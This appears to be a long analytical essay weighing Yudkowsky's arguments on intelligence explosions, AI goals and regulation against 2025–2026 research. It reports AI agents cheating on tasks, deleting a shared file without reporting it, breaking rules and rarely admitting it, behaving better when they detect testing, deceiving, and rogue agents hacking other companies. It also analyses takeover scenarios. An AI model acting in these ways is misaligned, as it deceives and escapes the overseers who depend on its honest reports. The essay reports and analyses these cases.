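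Yudkowsky replied that animal and human brains were the right precedents, and that farming, one of the growth spurts on Hanson's list, set too low a standard. He blamed Engelbart's failure largely on low "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. A computer mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't make them any cleverer. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams.

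They disagreed partly about whether one project would leave all the others behind, and Hanson has done better on this so far. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. They come from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanson's argument against acceleration has held up less well. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, so it could have Hanson's large community of builders inside its own data centres, provided the copies are capable of the insights.

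Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 technical report that fills the last 150 pages of the book. He framed the question in terms of returns on investment: how much more thinking power an AI gains by investing what it has. He wanted both sides to write down their return curves so that historical evidence could rule some out. In 2016 he told Horgan that this informal paper was "unfortunately probably still the best source out there".

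### Estimating the returns

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model these curves, starting with algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency rises when it takes less computing to train an AI to a given level. By one simple measure, the computing needed to train a model that matches the 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

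Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones directly, usually by using up the easy discoveries, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI to help with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if

s + (c × a) > 1

where s is the direct effect, c is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and a is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. Suppose that s is 0.4 and c is 0.5. Then a has to be more than 1.2. If the sum is exactly 1, progress is exponential, and if it is lower, growth slows down.

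This test is stricter than Yudkowsky's. If rounds are of equal length and k is 1.2, growth settles at 20 per cent a round, exactly on the line between acceleration and fizzling. By this test, Good also went too far when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an explosion, because even full automation won't do so if discoveries get harder quickly enough.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1. The software estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, including one that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published in 2025, are also below 1 without help from AI. The outcome therefore depends on how much AI contributes. The economists measure this in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity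 by at least 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate that the increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use.

By that estimate, AI is still in the fizzle regime. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

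Bottlenecks could push the other way. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips, so cleverer AI may simply produce a longer queue of experiments. People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research anyone could get out of unlimited computing while humans still have to do part of the work:

maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

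L is the amount of human labour, α is roughly the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, it raises the maximum only tenfold when extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all (σ = 0), and a hundredfold when σ is 0.5. More capable AI raises this maximum but doesn't supply the automated workers needed to approach it, so in this model capability gains alone can't sustain an acceleration. That also requires efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more AI researchers.

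### AI doing AI research

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the industry did not yet have self-improving AI but did have "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". A year later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far this had gone at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

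This is the best evidence so far against a fizzle, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A single doubling of speed also doesn't show that k is above 1, because the next doubling might take more effort than AI can supply.

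Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of the work, the choice of experiments, on more open-ended problems. They gave 20 models eight problems in areas such as selecting training data. The model proposed experiments, and a separate AI, the same one each time, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. A model scores 2 if it matches in 20 hours what the expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

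The models are reaching good answers much sooner, which looks explosive, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found no invented component in any of them. The human experts invented nothing either, so the 40-hour limit may explain this better than a lack of imagination in machines.

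TasteVal gives models the problem to solve, and they do worse when they have to judge which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance and an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test would also give a low score to a brilliant idea that no human had thought of, so it can't distinguish poor taste from originality.

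METR's staff had a similar experience when they asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the organisation's real work, and none reached the standard it expects of an employee on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. But the models are catching up. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his job in February, the AI failed every task. By October, the leading models averaged 65 per cent on an expanded set of tasks, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

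How much these weaknesses matter depends on whether AI research still needs people. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that AI progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to humans. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Progress could therefore still fizzle if AI were superb at experiments but needed a person to choose the problems.

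### Timing it

Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody can use Moore's Law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. The 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency supports him, since doubling every two years over the same period would have given only about an elevenfold gain. But he understated the importance of hardware. As Cunningham and colleagues note, progress in algorithms has historically depended on increasing computing power. Companies got much of that increase by buying more chips, which Moore's Law doesn't predict either.

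He also said there was "no graph of progress" towards the threshold of strong self-improvement. That was true in 2016 but is now out of date. METR plots the length of tasks AI can finish, TasteVal plots skill at choosing experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues have proposed where the threshold lies.

The graphs haven't made the date much clearer. The title of METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the warning that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". TasteVal's trend steepened sharply in December 2025. Over ten months, scores would have risen by a factor of about 1.6 on the old trend, compared with a factor of ten on the new one. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and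 the date isn't firm if changing one assumption moves it by a year and a half. Yudkowsky's advice to keep a wide range of dates, and not to mistake ignorance for evidence that AI is far away, has held up better than his remark about graphs.

Yudkowsky said that the threshold for self-improvement should not be far above the human level, because humans can do computer science. But thousands of specialists do AI research together, so an AI may have to match a whole laboratory.

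### A measurement that would tell

To tell whether self-improving AI would explode or fizzle, researchers would have to give each new generation of AI the same research work, with the same staff and chips, and measure how much faster the work went than with the previous generation. They would then compare the speed-up with how much harder the next improvement had become. If the speed-up outpaced the added difficulty over several generations, progress would sustain itself. If the difficulty grew faster, AI could keep improving only as long as companies kept adding people and chips.

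METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the first half. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent a point compounds to 1.8 times over about four points on Epoch's index, so this gain would meet it if the two models were no more than four points apart and if the gain held for AI research in general. Speeding up a script is an unusually well-defined problem, so the same test on less well-defined ones would be more informative.

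Measuring the difficulty requires figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, and a company could give the same reason for withholding these figures.

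## Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and whether to prepare now

Horgan said he liked to think superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realise that violence is stupid, and asked Yudkowsky whether this was naive. "I think so," Yudkowsky replied. An intelligence explosion would be harmless if the resulting superintelligence wished people well, so Yudkowsky's case for danger needs a separate argument about what it would want.

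### Whether violence is stupid

Yudkowsky pictures every possible design for a mind as a point in an enormous sphere. All the humans who ever lived fit into a tiny dot because they share a brain design, and unusual people extend the dot only slightly. In his view, "artificial intelligence" is a name for everything outside the dot. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask what superintelligences want, as if they were a distant tribe with exotic customs. The answer depends on which design the builders reach.

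Horgan hoped that any sufficiently clever mind would reject violence. Yudkowsky appealed to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't tell them what to want in the first place. An instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal, can be stupid, such as burning down a house to keep warm. A terminal goal, which the agent wants for its own sake, can't be stupid in that way. Yudkowsky said that calling it stupid is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word.

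His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It could know that people don't want to die and ignore this without making a mistake in reasoning, because it isn't trying to answer the question a person asks, "What should I do?"

Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, agents that have preferences about their own preferences and haven't fully worked them out. For example, a man who wants to be kind may decide by that standard that his wish for revenge is stupid. Horgan's hope is therefore reasonable for an AI with unfinished, human-like ideals. The paperclip maximizer has no such ideals because Yudkowsky imagined it that way, so the example can't show how many real AIs would resemble it.

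The paperclip maximizer is dangerous because people are made of atoms it could use for something else, not because it hates anyone. Matter and energy help with almost any terminal goal, so Yudkowsky tentatively expected "partial but not total convergence", in which many AIs would seek both for very different reasons. The convergence is only partial because people who understood the sphere of possible AIs well enough could pick out one that didn't want to hurt them.

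Horgan might have meant, more practically, that violence is a bad way to get anything because the victims hit back. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the AI's gain and the second is the humans'. The last row adds an option that isn't in the ordinary game.

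| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| AI takes everything | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

In a single round of the ordinary game, defecting scores higher whatever the other side does, but cooperating can score higher over repeated rounds. Over ten rounds of a game with no known end, an AI that cooperates with cooperative humans gains 30. If it defects from the start and they retaliate, it gains 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the next nine, for a total of 14. But an AI that can take everything gains 100 whatever the humans choose. Yudkowsky said that past this point, people have either built something that doesn't want to hurt them or already lost.

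The last row depends on the assumptions that the attempt can't fail and that the AI doesn't care what happens to the humans. If failure left the AI with nothing, seizing everything would beat cooperation only with more than a 30 per cent chance of success. An AI that cared about the humans would not score their ruin as a 10. People can therefore protect themselves by limiting what an AI can do or by getting its goals right.

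### Getting the goals right

Horgan asked whether superintelligences would have anything like sexual desire. Yudkowsky said engineers could perhaps give an AI such a desire if they had solved two general problems and also found a kind of AI in which "being horny" made sense. He saw no point in doing this and compared it to building an aeroplane that could mate with birds. The two general problems he named also matter for safety.

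Engineers have to build an AI that keeps the same goals as it improves itself. If each rewrite of its software had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its goals, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. An AI that understood this risk would try to protect its goals, and it would protect bad ones as carefully as good ones. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would try to keep its goal because it would make fewer paperclips without it.

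The goals also have to be the right ones, and Yudkowsky warned that things that seem simple to people are hard to specify. Someone who asks for more disk space doesn't list all the files that must stay.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The argument from Hume shows that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Engineers don't choose at random from all possible minds. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which might make them much more like human minds than most possible minds are.

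Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tried to close this gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and that nobody can read its motives from those numbers. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced a species that craves ice cream. They expect training to go wrong in a similar way, producing AIs that behave well in training and pursue something else once they have more power.

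After reading a draft of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote in a blog post of the same name that he didn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". Philosophers call the claim that they are independent the orthogonality thesis. Aaronson compared it to the belief that having a PhD makes a person no less likely to become a Nazi, and he was sceptical of its strong forms. One reader suggested as a counterexample that making paperclips and curing disease would both require a large industrial base and research into materials. Aaronson replied that this sounded more like the convergence that worries people such as Yudkowsky.

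Aaronson's doubt is reasonable, but a loose link between intelligence and goodness would not be enough to make a superintelligence safe. Even if education makes people kinder on average, some Nazis had doctorates. Aaronson himself thought a reader who agreed with only a quarter of the book should still want governments to be more cautious.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, rejected the comparison with evolution. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They argued that natural selection can only change genes, which don't contain anything an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they considered it more like raising a child. They said a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will almost certainly come to agree.

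This weakens the ice cream analogy considerably. But upbringing is only partly reassuring, since most thieves were taught as children that theft was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour such as a chatbot praising Hitler as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues also said that this misbehaviour looks human, because Hitler was human. A reader of the essay replied that goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous, and that one superintelligent person with selfish wishes would be a disaster too.

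The essay's main charge is that nothing could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They also say that their theory predicts blackmail and cheating by models. Bayes's theorem limits how far they can discount friendliness while counting misbehaviour as support. Suppose such misbehaviour had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if alignment is very hard and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at even odds should raise their probability that alignment is very hard to 60 per cent on seeing misbehaviour, but would have had to lower it to 20 per cent if none had ever appeared.

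Barnett and colleagues call this way of arguing closer to theology than science. This is a better version of Horgan's charge because it concerns the method, not the believers' motives. As another reader answered, a logical argument about a future machine can be sound before there is a machine to test, but it is hard to see how untested reasoning could justify very high confidence. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

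### Three unsettled questions

Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, thought Yudkowsky and Soares left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

He thought the best reason for optimism about alignment was that AI could help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus found it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to be useful and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

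Kraus's doubts that humanity would be defeated come from a story that takes up three chapters of the book. An AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus pointed out that each step is also a chance to stop it. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AIs could read everything a more powerful one writes. In the payoff table, these precautions lower an AI's chance of succeeding if it tries to take everything. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, and that the AIs guarding Sable might join it. Aaronson also suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow a machine that the story has consuming the Earth's surface within days.

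What happens first matters because Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity gets one try. Engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs will be like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and people can find and fix problems. How long that period lasts depends on how fast AIs improve themselves. If an intelligence explosion took weeks, there would be little time to fix anything.

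### Misbehaviour in 2026

Current AIs vary widely in how often they cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, testing agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) described an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

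That agent followed the literal instruction rather than doing what the person wanted, which is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's specification problem. All five models that the British government's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks also broke the rules, though nobody had prompted them to. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models admitted this was wrong less than half the time when testers asked them about it afterwards.

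Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see others' work. Among those who saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents who had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not seen one.

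These results show that companies don't yet reliably get the behaviour they train for, but not that any model has a terminal goal of its own, much less that one wants the atoms people are made of. An agent that cheats to pass a test is still trying to pass the test it was given. The results also don't show whether goals would survive repeated self-improvement, because none of these agents was rewriting itself.

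Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score suggests that developers can train away most cheating, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed. This was a quick experiment on one kind of task, but it illustrates the problem of before and after, because a superintelligence that could tell a test from real use might pass every test and still be dangerous.

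OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones, so greater capability had not made it more honest. But OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it.

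OpenAI had been slower that summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI gave only a partial account in late July. Kraus had complained that nobody in the Sable story suspects a rogue AI. In 2026 people did discover the rogue agents, but it took them a while.

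### Malaria nets and nanomachines

Horgan also complained that the Singularity distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky answered by describing two worlds that nobody would want to end up in.

Yudkowsky described two possible worlds. In one, his institute's work was never necessary, perhaps because superintelligence is impossible, the tricks that control weak AIs also work on strong ones, or moral internalism is true. By moral internalism he meant that every sufficiently advanced AI is bound to be nice. The money spent on alignment could then have bought mosquito nets. In the other world, which he thought was the probable one, people buy the nets and fight climate change but fail to solve alignment, and the children they saved from malaria grow up to be killed by nanomachines in their sleep. He warned that the nanomachines were a vivid detail he couldn't vouch for.

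He went too far in saying that the nets would end up "making no difference" in the second world. A child who survives malaria in 2016 and dies in 2040 has had 24 more years of life. The comparison also leaves out a third world, in which people start alignment research early and it doesn't help.

Suppose a sum of money could save 1,000 children with mosquito nets. If a superintelligence would kill all 8.3 billion people, spending the same sum on alignment saves more lives on average as long as it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than about one in eight million. But nobody can measure such a small effect, and it might be negative. One of Horgan's readers made a comparison with Pascal's Wager, which does fit the tiny chance that any particular donation prevents the disaster.

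The early effort may have backfired. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that the ten-year head start had achieved nothing significant, because useful alignment work needs an actual AI to work on. Aaronson agreed that in 2008 Yudkowsky's circle had no good answer when he asked what they wanted him to do. He added that Yudkowsky's warnings had contributed directly to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so may have sped up what Yudkowsky feared.

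A small charity can't have drawn much money or attention away from climate change in 2016. The charge of distraction has more force now that AI is a major political subject, and another commenter repeated it, saying that talk of a takeover distracts from the harm AI does today. Aaronson replied that in 2015 people would have said the same about worrying that AI might write college essays or solve Olympiad problems. This is a good answer to the charge of fantasy, but it doesn't show that worrying in 2015 did any good.

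The case for preparing no longer depends on sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism. Ege Erdil, one of the three founders who called Yudkowsky's arguments unfalsifiable, debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave around a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. They disagreed about how much the niceness of current AIs shows about future ones, but both thought civilisation needed a plan.

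### From an island to a treaty

Yudkowsky told Horgan that his plan was a "Manhattan Project on an island somewhere". Its researchers would be paid as well as at a top hedge fund, and they could share their work with one another without publishing it, which he thought would bring the end of the world closer. He didn't propose a ban. With computers everywhere, he couldn't see how any law would delay AI for very long unless he had magical powers or an unshakeable regime.

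By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

He changed his view partly because he lost hope in the research. In April 2022 he announced, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". The book says the problem is far beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill. Putting researchers on an island is a good plan if they need a few quiet decades, but not if AI companies will build a superintelligence before they finish.

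In 2016 Yudkowsky called AI a software problem, and governments can't keep track of every computer. But the leading models now need huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count more easily. A ban also has more supporters than it did then. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

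Others who take the danger seriously want less than a permanent halt. Aaronson asks for safety and transparency regulation, and for more alignment research. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who recently joined its board, wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

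Yudkowsky's 2016 objection to legal limits on AI research still applies to his own treaty. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a model that needs a monitored data centre today may need far fewer chips in a few years. A treaty that only limited chips would therefore weaken over time, which is a reason to stop the research too. But some of that research needs only a few people and ordinary computers, and his objection was that no law could hold such work back for long.
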